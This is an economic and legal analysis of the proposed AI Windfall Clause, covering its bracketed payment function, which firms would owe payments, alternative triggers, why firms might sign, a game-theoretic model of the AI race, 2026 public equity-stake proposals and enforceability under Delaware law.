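| 2% | $2.53 trillion | $264 billion | 10.5% |
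| 5% | $6.31 trillion | $1.02 trillion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | $2.28 trillion | 18.1% |
| 20% | $25.3 trillion | $8.60 trillion | 34.0% |

O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that companies already knew. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and 20% is slightly less than the US corporate tax rate of 21%. They found it hard to imagine any firm reaching the 50% bracket. With a profit margin of 20%, a firm would need revenue of at least half of GWP, and no company has come anywhere near that size. They equated this with half of all the revenue in the world, which overstates the difficulty a little, because total revenue also counts what businesses sell to one another, while GWP counts only the value each business adds.

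### The six design aims

O'Keefe and colleagues listed six properties that any windfall function should have:

- Transparency: outsiders should find it easy to work out what a firm owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the sum owed should depend on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks extraordinary today may look modest in a much richer world.
- Adequacy: payments should be large enough to do something about the unemployment and inequality that motivate the clause.
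- Pre-windfall commitment: a firm should owe small sums before it reaches windfall profits, so that it and the distributor get used to the arrangement while little money is involved. Early payments are also evidence that the firm meant to be bound.
- Incentive alignment: a firm should always be better off earning more.
- Competitiveness: a signatory should still be able to invest and compete with firms that have not signed.

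The brackets preserve a firm's incentive to earn more. Suppose instead that a firm owed 20% of all its profits as soon as they passed 1% of GWP. In 2026, a firm earning $1.26 trillion would owe nothing, and one earning $1.27 trillion would owe $254 billion. The second firm would have to raise its profits to about $1.58 trillion to keep as much as the first. Below that level, it would have an incentive to hold its profits under the threshold, perhaps by buying equipment it did not need. Under the brackets, the extra $10 billion would add about $1.4 billion to its payment.

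Brackets remove the cliff, but the rate on a firm's next dollar of profit still jumps from 1% to 20% when its profits reach 1% of GWP. Income taxes have similar kinks, and the economist Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans cluster at one of them, the income where a tax credit stops growing. A firm could respond similarly by delaying income or bringing forward costs. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a rate that rises continuously, which would remove the kinks, but thought it might be harder to understand.

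Some of the aims conflict. A higher rate would make the payments more adequate but leave the firm with less to invest than rivals that had not signed. The early payments help the parties practise, but O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that they could make signatories harder to find.

Transparency depends on which measure of gross world product (GWP) the contract names. The International Monetary Fund (2026) put world output for 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. A firm that earned $2 trillion in 2025 would owe about $174 billion on the first figure and $18 billion on the second. The 2020 report measured companies' 2018 profits against World Bank output at market exchange rates, but took the $268 trillion in its second example from an OECD forecast at purchasing power parity.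 Its description of the function does not specify which kind of figure to use.

Economists also revise GWP. In October the IMF (2025) projected output of $123.6 trillion for 2026, and by April 2026 it had raised that to $126.3 trillion. An upward revision of that size lowers the payment by about $5 billion for any firm in the 20% bracket. Figures for past years change too. O'Keefe and colleagues used a World Bank figure of $85.8 trillion for 2018, while the IMF now gives $87.2 trillion. A contract could settle which figure applies by naming one institution, one measure and one publication date.

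### Who passes 0.1% now

In their report, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company with profits above 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), the Saudi state oil company Aramco. They put its 2018 profits at $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP, and those of Apple, the next most profitable company, at $59.5 billion, or about 0.06%. These appear to be profits after tax, although the windfall function uses profits before tax. Before tax, Aramco earned more than $200 billion and Apple about $73 billion, or 0.085% of GWP, which still left Aramco as the only company above 0.1%.

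In 2025, 0.1% of GWP was $118 billion, and at least five companies earned more than that. The table compares the pre-tax profits in their annual accounts with GWP for 2025, although their financial years end in different months.

| Company | Financial year ending | Profit before tax | Share of 2025 GWP | Payment under the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | December 2025 | More than $150 billion | More than 0.12% | More than $300 million |
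| Alphabet | December 2025 | About $159 billion | 0.13% | $410 million |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | About $141 billion | 0.12% | $230 million |
| Apple | September 2025 | About $133 billion | 0.11% | $150 million |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | About $124 billion | 0.10% | $50 million |

None of these companies has signed a Windfall Clause. If the four technology companies had signed one in 2020, they would now owe a total of about $840 million a year, or 0.15% of their combined profits. This is roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues wanted from the 1% bracket, which would let the firms and the distributor practise with sums too small to matter much to any of them.

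A company can pass 0.1% without a windfall from AI. Apple still earns most of its money from phones, and Aramco's profits follow the price of oil. In October 2026 the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% that year because of the war in the Middle East, while oil stayed above $100 a barrel, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Under the function, Aramco's payment would rise or fall with the war. Nvidia is the only one of the five companies whose profits come mainly from the AI boom, and it sells chips instead of building the leading models.

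Accounting profits also include gains a company has not turned into cash. Alphabet's 2025 total includes about $30 billion of income from outside its normal operations, much of it from increases in the value of companies it part-owns. Alphabet is one of Anthropic's largest backers, so a rise in Anthropic's value could increase what Alphabet owed under a windfall clause, even if Anthropic had not signed one. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, by contrast, reduced its profits.

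All five companies' profits were far below 1% of GWP, which was $1.18 trillion in 2025. Alphabet's would have had to be more than seven times as large to reach that threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues had found no company in history whose profits would have put it in the 20% bracket.

### How far OpenAI and Anthropic are from 1%

In 2026, 1% of gross world product is about $1.26 trillion. A firm that keeps 30% of its revenue as pre-tax profit would need $4.2 trillion of revenue to earn that much, about six times Amazon's 2025 revenue.

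Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue of $60 billion in 2026 and a 30% profit margin. That margin is generous, since OpenAI reportedly expects to spend far more cash than it brings in until 2030. Each company would make $18 billion a year in profit and would need about 70 times as much to reach 1% of GWP. The table shows when it would reach each threshold if its margin stayed the same and GWP grew by 4.6% a year, the average rate in the IMF's dollar projections for 2026 to 2031.

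| Yearly revenue growth | Passes 0.1% of GWP | Passes 1% of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2037 | 2050 |
| 50% | 2032 | 2038 |
| 100% | 2030 | 2033 |

Doubling the starting revenue or the margin would bring each date forward by about one year at 100% growth, two years at 50% and four years at 25%. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the exact 2026 figures. But fast growth is hard to sustain at this scale. In the fastest case, a company's revenue would double seven years in a row and reach $7.7 trillion in 2033, more than 4% of GWP. If both companies did this, their combined revenue would be nearly 9% of GWP.

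The largest existing companies start much closer to the trigger. Nvidia's profits would pass 1% of world output around 2035 if they grew by 30% a year from their level in the year to January 2026. A clause that only AI laboratories signed could therefore not cover the first company to earn a windfall.

### Where profit is a poor measure

A firm that spends its income on growth can become very powerful without reporting much profit. Suppose a signatory would have earned $2 trillion in 2026 but spent half of it on research and training new models. It would report $1 trillion and owe about $9 billion, compared with $159 billion without that spending. Reported profit also depends on accounting rules. A company normally deducts the cost of renting computing power straight away but spreads the cost of its own data centres over several years. During rapid expansion, a firm that rents can therefore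 report lower profits than one that builds.

This is partly deliberate, because O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to stay competitive and not have to cut investment to unacceptably low levels. If the spending pays off, the firm will report larger profits later and owe more. But a controlling shareholder who cared more about power than dividends could reinvest indefinitely, and the public would receive almost nothing. The profit cap had a similar weakness, since it depended on OpenAI paying out money that it could choose to keep.

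Competition may pass most of the gains from AI to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with consumers receiving most of the rest. If AI added $50 trillion a year to the world economy and its developers kept the same share, together they would earn $1.1 trillion a year. Even if one firm earned all of it, that would be less than 1% of GWP in 2026, and a smaller share still once the extra output was added to GWP.

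If customers gained this much, the clause would be less necessary. But cheap AI services would not replace the wages of people who lost their jobs, and many customers would be companies, whose shareholders might keep the savings.

Economic growth also raises the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues intended this, but the breakthroughs their clause is meant for could cause much of that growth. A firm earning $2 trillion would owe $159 billion at the projected GWP for 2026 but only about $17 billion if GWP were twice as large. Khaleej Times reported that the IMF's slightly better growth forecast in October 2026 was largely due to investment in AI infrastructure, so spending on AI is already raising the threshold slightly.

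Suppose, using Nordhaus's figure, that one firm kept 2.2% of all the output AI added and had no other profits. GWP would have to grow by about 83% before the firm's profits reached 1% of GWP. If two firms split that income equally, GWP would have to grow to eleven times its starting level before either reached 1%. If three firms split it equally, each would keep about 0.73% of the added output, so none would ever reach 1%. The result is very sensitive to the share firms keep, and AI companies might keep more than past innovators did, especially if few of them could build the best systems.

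Under the 2020 report's brackets, firms owe less in total when the same profits are divided among more of them. If ten firms each earned 0.9% of GWP in 2026, they would make $11.4 trillion together and owe about $101 billion, or $12 for each person in the world. A single firm earning the same total would owe about $2 trillion, or nearly $250 a person.

The profits may also go to suppliers. O'Keefe and colleagues defined a firm broadly, as an entity that builds or uses AI systems capable of generating windfall profits. But a chip designer, a chip factory and a cloud company could all earn large profits from selling to such firms. The clause would not cover suppliers that had not signed it, and the profits of each one that had might stay below 1% of world output.

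Some developers, such as government laboratories, could build the most valuable AI in the world without making a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues counted nations and universities as possible firms, and noted that the clause would need a different unit for organisations not run for profit.

### Revenue, market value and sector-wide triggers

| Measure | What it captures that a single firm's profit does not | Main weakness |
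|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Growth that a firm pays for by reinvesting | Hits firms with thin margins hardest |
| Market value | Profits that investors expect in future | Volatile, and a firm could owe money while making a loss |
| Combined profits of the AI sector | Windfalls that several firms share | Each firm's payment depends on its rivals' profits |

Revenue is harder to hold down than profit, because heavy spending reduces a company's profit but not its reported sales. At a 30% margin, profits of 1% of GWP correspond to revenue of 3.3% of GWP. But margins vary widely, so a payment of 1% of revenue would take one thirtieth of the profits of a firm with a 30% margin and a fifth of the profits of a firm with a 5% margin. Revenue also counts some money more than once, for example when a cloud company resells a laboratory's models and both record the sale.

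O'Keefe and colleagues thought a function based on market value was "especially promising". Managers can easily hold down reported profits, but shareholders would object if they tried to hold down the stock price. A market-value trigger would also respond earlier. If investors pay 25 times a company's profits after a 20% tax, a firm with pre-tax profits of 1% of GWP is worth about 20% of GWP, or $25 trillion in 2026. By that rule, Nvidia's profits in the year to January 2026 would make it worth about 2.4% of GWP, but at the end of 2025 investors valued it at more than $4 trillion, or over 3.4%, because they were already paying for growth that its profits did not yet show. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion was about 0.7% of GWP.

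Stock prices can also fall quickly, so a firm might pass the trigger during a bubble and then lose half its value. A contract could use the average price over several years to reduce this risk. The firm might also have no profits to pay from. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested another variant that avoids this problem, in which a firm would issue new shares to a nonprofit when its profits or market value passed a set level. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, but the company would not need to find any cash.

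The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is similar, since it pays the Foundation in stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold, but it measures OpenAI against its own starting value instead of the world economy. From OpenAI's October 2025 value of $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make it worth $5 trillion, or about 4% of GWP in 2026. That is far below the 20% of GWP that corresponds to the Windfall Clause's 20% bracket, so the warrant could start to pay long before a Windfall Clause required a large donation.

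The 2020 report also considered fixed profit thresholds in dollars, but these would not meet the aim of scale-sensitivity. Under another variant, firms with a better chance of a windfall would promise less, because the same promise has a higher expected cost for them. This might persuade a market leader to sign, but it would reduce the payment from the firm most likely to owe one.

Economic models of the clause often leave out thresholds. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the firm that wins a race to transformative AI donates a fixed share of its prize. That is enough to study how a pledge changes competition, but a contract would still have to define the prize. Under a flat pledge of 10% of all profits, Alphabet would have owed about $16 billion for 2025, compared with about $410 million under the brackets. Few companies would agree to such a pledge before any breakthrough.

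A sector-wide trigger would solve the problem of the ten firms at 0.9%. The parties would add up the profits of all AI companies, apply the function to the total and divide the bill in proportion to each firm's profits. Together, the ten firms would then owe about $2 trillion, or roughly 18% of their profits. But someone would have to decide which profits came from AI. A search engine, a car maker and a bank might all use AI throughout their business, and each would argue that it was not an AI company.

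Adding up only the signatories' profits would avoid that argument but create a worse incentive. If two firms each earned 0.9% of GWP in 2026, each would owe about $10 billion under its own clause, but about $107 billion if they pooled their profits. A firm that had already signed would therefore want its rivals to stay out, even though the clause needs as many signatories as possible.

The trigger could also depend on AI's effects instead of its profits, for example on a large fall in the share of world income that goes to workers. This would match the clause's purpose better than any firm's accounts do, but it would not show who should pay, and the figures arrive slowly and vary in quality between countries. It might work best alongside a profit measure, with a fall in workers' share lowering the profit threshold.

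### How likely the trigger is to fire

A windfall function with several brackets has no single trigger, so for convenience O'Keefe and colleagues say that a clause is triggered once the firm owes more than 10% of each extra dollar. In their function, this happens at 1% of GWP. No company has ever met that standard, though several would already owe the small payments that start at 0.1% of GWP if they had signed.

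A firm will owe a large sum only if AI creates enormous value, AI suppliers keep much of that value as profit, one company holds most of the profit, and that company has signed. Suppose the first condition has a 50% chance of being met by 2050, and the second and third each have a 30% chance, given the conditions before them. If there is a 50% chance that the company has signed, the trigger has a probability of about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but the result stays below 10% unless most of them are much higher.

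Concentration is the most disputed of these conditions. O'Keefe and colleagues expected AI markets to favour a few large firms, because data and skills learned in one field can help in another and serving an extra customer costs little. They also listed reasons this might not happen, including methods that need less data and privacy laws that limit data collection. Events in 2026 were mostly evidence against concentration, since the lead passed between OpenAI and Anthropic within months. But one company could still win the race if its AI speeds up its own research so much that rivals cannot catch up.

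O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that their clause would probably never be triggered. They designed it for a narrow set of unlikely futures and hoped that other policies would deal with the rest. That approach is reasonable if governments adopt such policies. If they don't, a signatory could advertise its generosity for decades while AI profits, spread across a dozen companies, made their shareholders rich and many workers poorer.

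They also hoped a later version of the function could use profit levels that were "neither too likely nor too unlikely". Lowering every threshold tenfold would apply the 20% rate to profits above 0.1% of GWP. Alphabet would then have owed about $9 billion for 2025, so a company in its position would be pledging part of its current profits rather than profits it may never make.

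## Why a firm would sign a windfall clause

A Windfall Clause binds only firms that choose to sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI firms might sign because the benefits would begin at signing, while the costs would come much later, if at all.

### What a signatory gains

A signatory might win customers and hire more easily. Researchers at Google and Microsoft had already protested against uses of AI they disliked, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so even a much smaller saving would be valuable. But firms usually earn such reputations through years of visible conduct rather than a single promise.

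The clause could also reduce the risk that a government will seize a firm's assets or tax it heavily. A foreign government would have less reason to nationalise a company that had promised its citizens a share of the profits, and nationalising it would anger other countries that expected a share. O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière earned huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

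If a windfall would be heavily taxed anyway, a firm loses less by promising the money in advance, and it gets credit for generosity. But a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing the same profits, so a signatory might pay twice. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggested letting a well-designed global tax replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether a tax qualified.

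Most of these benefits depend on publicity, which may create legal problems. A study of how to draft the clause under English law, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, advises signatories and industry bodies not to "loudly champion" it, to avoid breaking competition law. A firm that followed this advice would gain less goodwill and could do little to persuade its rivals to sign.

### The expected cost

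The estimate of $649 million assumes that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year from 2060 onwards. O'Keefe and colleagues multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The first payment, 41 years away, is therefore worth 0.9⁴¹, or about 1.33%, of its face value, and all the payments together are worth:

$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 = $64.9 billion

A 1% chance of owing that much costs $649 million.

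Multiplying by 0.9 for each year is equivalent to a discount rate of about 11.1%. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1 for each year, which makes the payments worth $107.9 billion and the expected cost about $1.08 billion. That is 2.6 times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year, instead of 1.6 times.

Correcting for inflation raises the estimate further. The $488 billion is in 2010 dollars, but the 10% discount rate is an approximate cost of capital for internet software firms, and such rates normally include expected inflation. Taking 2% inflation out of the rate brings the expected cost to about $3 billion, which a large technology company could still easily afford.

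The cost grows quickly as the windfall gets closer and more likely. The table uses the true 10% rate and keeps the payments the same. The chances after 2019 are illustrative. The last column shows the yearly benefit the firm would need from signing, through lower wages, extra sales and reduced political risk, to cover the expected cost.

| Year | Chance of a windfall from 2060 | Expected cost of the promise | Yearly benefit needed to break even |
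|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1% | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2030 | 2% | $6.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2040 | 5% | $40 billion | $4 billion |
| 2050 | 20% | $414 billion | $41 billion |
| 2055 | 50% | $1.67 trillion | $167 billion |

The cost rises about 1,500-fold between 2019 and 2055, because a windfall becomes 50 times as likely and the shorter wait multiplies the cost by about 31. Goodwill could plausibly be worth $100 million a year to a large company, but not $167 billion.

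Signing a windfall clause may no longer be cheap for a leading AI company. Suppose that in 2026 a firm has a 10% chance of earning 2% of GWP every year from 2036. Under the brackets, it would then owe about $264 billion a year at 2026 GWP. The expected cost of the promise would be about $112 billion, or 13% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation.

### The signing paradox

The firms most willing to sign are therefore the ones least likely to owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues made this point in response to the worry that signing would look like a boast about future dominance. They argued that a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, so a signature is, if anything, evidence that the firm does not expect one soon.

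That answers the charge of boasting but weakens the case for the clause. A campaign could collect many signatures from firms that will never earn a windfall and fail to sign up the one that does. A leading firm might also hesitate to sign because investors could conclude that its managers doubt its prospects.

O'Keefe and colleagues called the project "time-sensitive" because signing early costs a firm little. Signing may also help a firm that loses the race to AGI, since a winner that had also signed would have to share its profits.

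### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack examined that second benefit in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They extended a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms race to build transformative AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The race works as follows:

1. Each of n firms has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It measures how fast the firm could build the AI without any precautions.
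2. Each firm chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins.
3. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s. The firm with the highest score wins.
4. A disaster leaves every firm with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

If the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second firm, Δ, and the enmity between firms, e. The winner chooses s = Δ/e when its lead is smaller than e, and full safety otherwise. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. A bigger lead lets the winner take more care, but greater enmity leads it to take less because its rivals race harder.

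The clause requires the winner to donate a share τ of its prize. Firms value these donations at 1 − d, where d is "donation enmity". If d is 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and if d is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. The new payoffs, if there is no disaster, are:

- winner: 1 − τd
- loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

Losers now benefit from part of the prize, so losing is less painful and firms have less reason to cut corners. In the formula for safety, enmity falls from e to e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

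Suppose the winner in the earlier example had pledged half its prize and d is 0.3. Enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the winner raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.68. The winner's expected payoff, which accounts for the risk of disaster, rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.41. The winner gains despite giving away half its prize because it is much more likely to have a prize.

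### Three findings about who joins and who stays

Bova and colleagues found that, in a wide range of scenarios, firms gain by joining. Their standard case has two firms, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is about 23% and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to race, so both choose full safety and expect 1 − d. Both firms therefore gain by joining as long as d is below about 0.42.

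In the model, firms are also more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the average risk of disaster rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33. Joining is then worthwhile for any d up to about 0.67. Firms would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than have the prize go to the chosen causes.

"Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" also finds that firms rarely wish to withdraw from a clause once they learn who is ahead. The paper bases this on a comparison of clauses that firms sign before they know one another's capabilities with clauses they sign afterwards. In many cases, the later clauses were acceptable over a wider range of d.

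That conclusion is too strong, because a leader who would accept some new clause may still want to escape the one it signed. Suppose both firms in the standard case pledged the whole prize and d is 0.3. A leader who keeps the pledge expects a payoff of 0.70. Without the pledge, its expected payoff equals its safety level, which is above 0.70 whenever its lead exceeds 0.35. Under the model's assumptions, the leader would therefore prefer no clause in about 68% of two-firm races and 38% of five-firm races.

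Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a leader would want to weaken a strong early pledge, and that one far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway gains nothing from signing. They still maintained that leaders would prefer the original pledge to none, but in these cases their own formulas contradict this. The signing paradox therefore reappears during the race, when the firm most likely to owe the money learns that it is ahead.

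### The assumptions behind the results

- **Everyone signs.** The pledge takes effect only if every competitor has joined, so no firm is ever bound while a rival is free. One firm that refuses, perhaps in another country, can prevent the clause from ever taking effect.
- **The winner pays.** The model has no courts and no way to cheat.
- **Disaster hurts every firm equally.** Firms gain from safety because a disaster wipes out their own payoffs. If most of the harm fell on the public, they would have less reason to sign.
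- **Safety costs speed.** A firm cannot earn a windfall without facing this trade-off.
- **The pledge is large.** The strongest results involve giving away most or all of the prize. Under the 2020 report's brackets, a firm earning 2% of GWP would give away only about 10.5%. In the earlier example, that would raise the winner's safety from 0.40 to just 0.43.

The size of the pledge matters most in the current proposal. The brackets keep the cost low enough for firms to consider signing, but they also leave the winner of the race with most of its profits, so the pledge barely reduces the incentive to race.

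### Would investors go elsewhere?

If only some firms sign, investors may prefer those that have not. If two firms were equally likely to earn 2% of gross world product and only one had signed, the signatory would have about 10% less profit to share among its owners, so investors would pay less for its stock. It would then have more trouble raising money, and the firm that had not signed would be more likely to earn the windfall.

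O'Keefe and colleagues called this a "valid concern" and suggested paying in equity instead of cash. The distributor would hold stock options, or bonds that turn into shares if the firm earns a windfall. The firm could then raise money by selling new preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor's. New investors would avoid much of the cost, so the firm could compete for their money on nearly equal terms with other firms.

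The cost would then fall on existing owners, including founders and employees, who have the most influence over whether the firm signs. The firm might have to amend its certificate of incorporation to create the new shares. The contract would also need to limit how many senior shares the firm could issue, because otherwise the firm could reduce the distributor's claim to almost nothing.

### Does the clause give managers too much power?

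*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an EA Forum post, makes the opposite complaint, that the clause could make winning the AI race more attractive to the people who run AI firms. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a firm. Without a clause, they can spend 10% of the profits as they like. If the firm must donate half its profits and the chief executive chooses the causes, they can spend 5% on themselves and decide where another 50% goes.

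Very rich people often want to spend money on political and social causes, so many might prefer the second arrangement. The firm's other shareholders, including pension savers, would lose income to a fund that one person controlled. A rival chief executive who disagreed with that person's politics would have even more reason to race.

In Bova, Müller and Harack's model, everyone values the donations equally. If instead the winner values donations it directs as much as profit, and its rivals dislike those donations as much as its profits, the winner's payoff returns to 1 and the losers' to 1 − e, so the clause has no effect on safety. If managers would rather control a large charitable fund than receive their share of the profits, the clause makes the race worse.

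A reader of the post replied that the 2020 report did not propose to let managers choose. O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched three distributors, all outside the firm:

- a grant-making fund whose managers would come from different countries and could veto one another's suspicious grants;
- a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary;
- a fund that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

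For the first of these, they suggested giving an outside party a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money. But they also thought firms might want some influence over spending in return for signing, and that AI companies might sit on the third fund's oversight body. The post's author replied that managers would probably have a lot of discretion over how any real trust was set up.

The author's preferred remedy was to name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. If each firm had to send its windfall to the same trust, set up to benefit everyone, managers would gain no extra power by winning. Oversight by a firm's own board would help less, because many technology founders control their boards.

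### Has any firm signed?

No major AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. A Metaculus question opened in May 2020, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), gave firms until 2025. It closed with a forecast of 1% and resolved as "No". The EA Forum post also reports no known case of a firm setting up a legally binding trust for the purpose.

Anthropic came closest in October 2026. While preparing to go public, it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that the fund would receive another 2% of the shares, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had yet to announce.

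If each rise compounds on the last, a tenfold increase in value contains five such steps, and the fund could hold up to 15% of the company. A 100-fold increase contains eleven, and the fund could hold up to 27%. As with a windfall clause, the public's share grows with the company's success. But the first 5% has no trigger, and the board can choose whether to give the rest. The fund also belongs to Anthropic, so the objection about managers' power applies to it directly.

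According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Anthropic ruled out spending the money on lobbying or political giving but said little about who would choose the recipients. It promised more details in the coming months. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge.

Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give shares directly to the public, and promised one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National valued that promise at about $10.7 billion. Musk gave no further details.

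### Obligations that need no trigger

A tax on profits applies whether or not AI transforms the economy, and a government can enforce it against firms that would never sign a windfall clause. It also raises more than the clause at lower profits. A firm earning 1% of gross world product in 2026 would owe about $11 billion under the Windfall Clause, while a five-point rise in its corporate tax rate would cost it about $63 billion.

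O'Keefe and colleagues supported taxation but saw three weaknesses. A global tax was politically unrealistic, a firm that had already earned a windfall could lobby against a new tax, and national taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. A tax could also clash with the clause, because firms would calculate their donations from profits before tax. According to the EA Forum post, US companies can normally deduct donations only up to 10% of taxable income, so a very high tax and a 50% donation could together exceed a firm's profits.

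Giving the public shares now avoids both a distant trigger and a yearly tax bill. In 2025 Senator Kelly's office proposed an AI Horizon Fund paid for by the industry. In 2026 the discussion turned to ownership, and in June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out.

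In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation, its share would be worth about $43 billion. The aim, the newspaper wrote, was to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback" (quoted in Universal Asset Owners, *The State Buys In*). O'Keefe and colleagues had expected this political motive to persuade firms to sign windfall clauses, but it led OpenAI to offer stock instead of a share of a future windfall.

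The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a Senate bill, would go much further. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares, 90 days after becoming law. It covers AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI-related receipts, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The government would gain votes and board seats, and the fund would make payments to the public as it grew. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* put the stake at an estimated $7 trillion.

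Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). LPE Project argues that governments may collect taxes in forms other than cash, citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. But Maryland's tax did not take half of a business, so the case may not settle the matter.

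| Obligation | When it begins | What the firm gives up | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | At 0.1% of GWP, with large sums only above 1% | A share of its profits | Humanity, through a distributor |
| Higher corporate tax | When the law takes effect | A share of its profits | Mainly the taxing country's citizens |
| Altman's reported proposal | When the firm hands over the shares | 5% of its equity | The US public |
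| Senate bill | 90 days after enactment | 50% of its equity, with votes | The US public |
| Anthropic's fund | After stockholders approve it | 5% of its equity, and possibly more | Recipients that the fund selects |

Equity is easier to certify because nobody has to measure GWP or decide whether a windfall has occurred. It also grows with the company, including when the company reinvests its profits. A 5% stake is a claim on 5% of after-tax profits at every level. With a 21% tax rate, the Windfall Clause would give the public more than the stake only once profits passed about 1.2% of GWP, or $1.5 trillion in 2026, so equity does better in all but the less likely, extreme futures the clause was designed for.

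Prospect reported warnings from economists on the left and right that the US government, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to invest through a public fund. This objection wouldn't apply if companies donated the shares. A government that owned part of an AI company would also have a financial reason to regulate it lightly.

As of October 2026, the US plan was still undecided. When TIME asked Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to the government's purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat.

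None of the US proposals would guarantee anything to people in other countries, who may also lose work to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a project to build a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. Such a trust could receive donated shares or payments under a Windfall Clause, but it could not force companies to contribute.

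## Whether a windfall clause would hold in court

Unlike OpenAI's Charter, a Windfall Clause sets a formula for the sum owed, is signed by two parties, and gives a distributor the right to sue. Shareholders could still challenge it when the firm signs or when a large payment falls due, and the firm itself could try to get out of it. O'Keefe and colleagues assessed the clause mainly under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated.

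### Signing under Delaware law

Delaware law expressly allows companies to give to charity. Directors must give in the company's interest, but the business judgment rule leaves them wide discretion. A gift can be lawful even if its benefit to the company, such as goodwill, is intangible or uncertain. Delaware courts also require the gift to be "reasonable", and they use the 10% limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide.

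*Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990) concerned Occidental Petroleum's funding of a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The Delaware Court of Chancery found the gift "within the range of reasonableness" without choosing between the figures, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate donation.

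The precedent is limited because the judge was deciding whether to approve a settlement, so he assessed the strength of the shareholders' claims without trying them. The sums were also far smaller than those a windfall clause could involve. Under the 2020 brackets, a firm earning 2% of GWP would give away 10.5% of its pre-tax profits, which is close to the disputed range, but a firm earning 20% of GWP would give away 34%.

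O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the directors signed it, not by the size of the eventual payment. That cost is the sum of the possible payments, each multiplied by its probability and discounted for the delay. Judges defer to directors partly because hindsight makes a sensible risk look reckless. In the report's 2019 example, the expected cost was small enough for a large technology company to justify.

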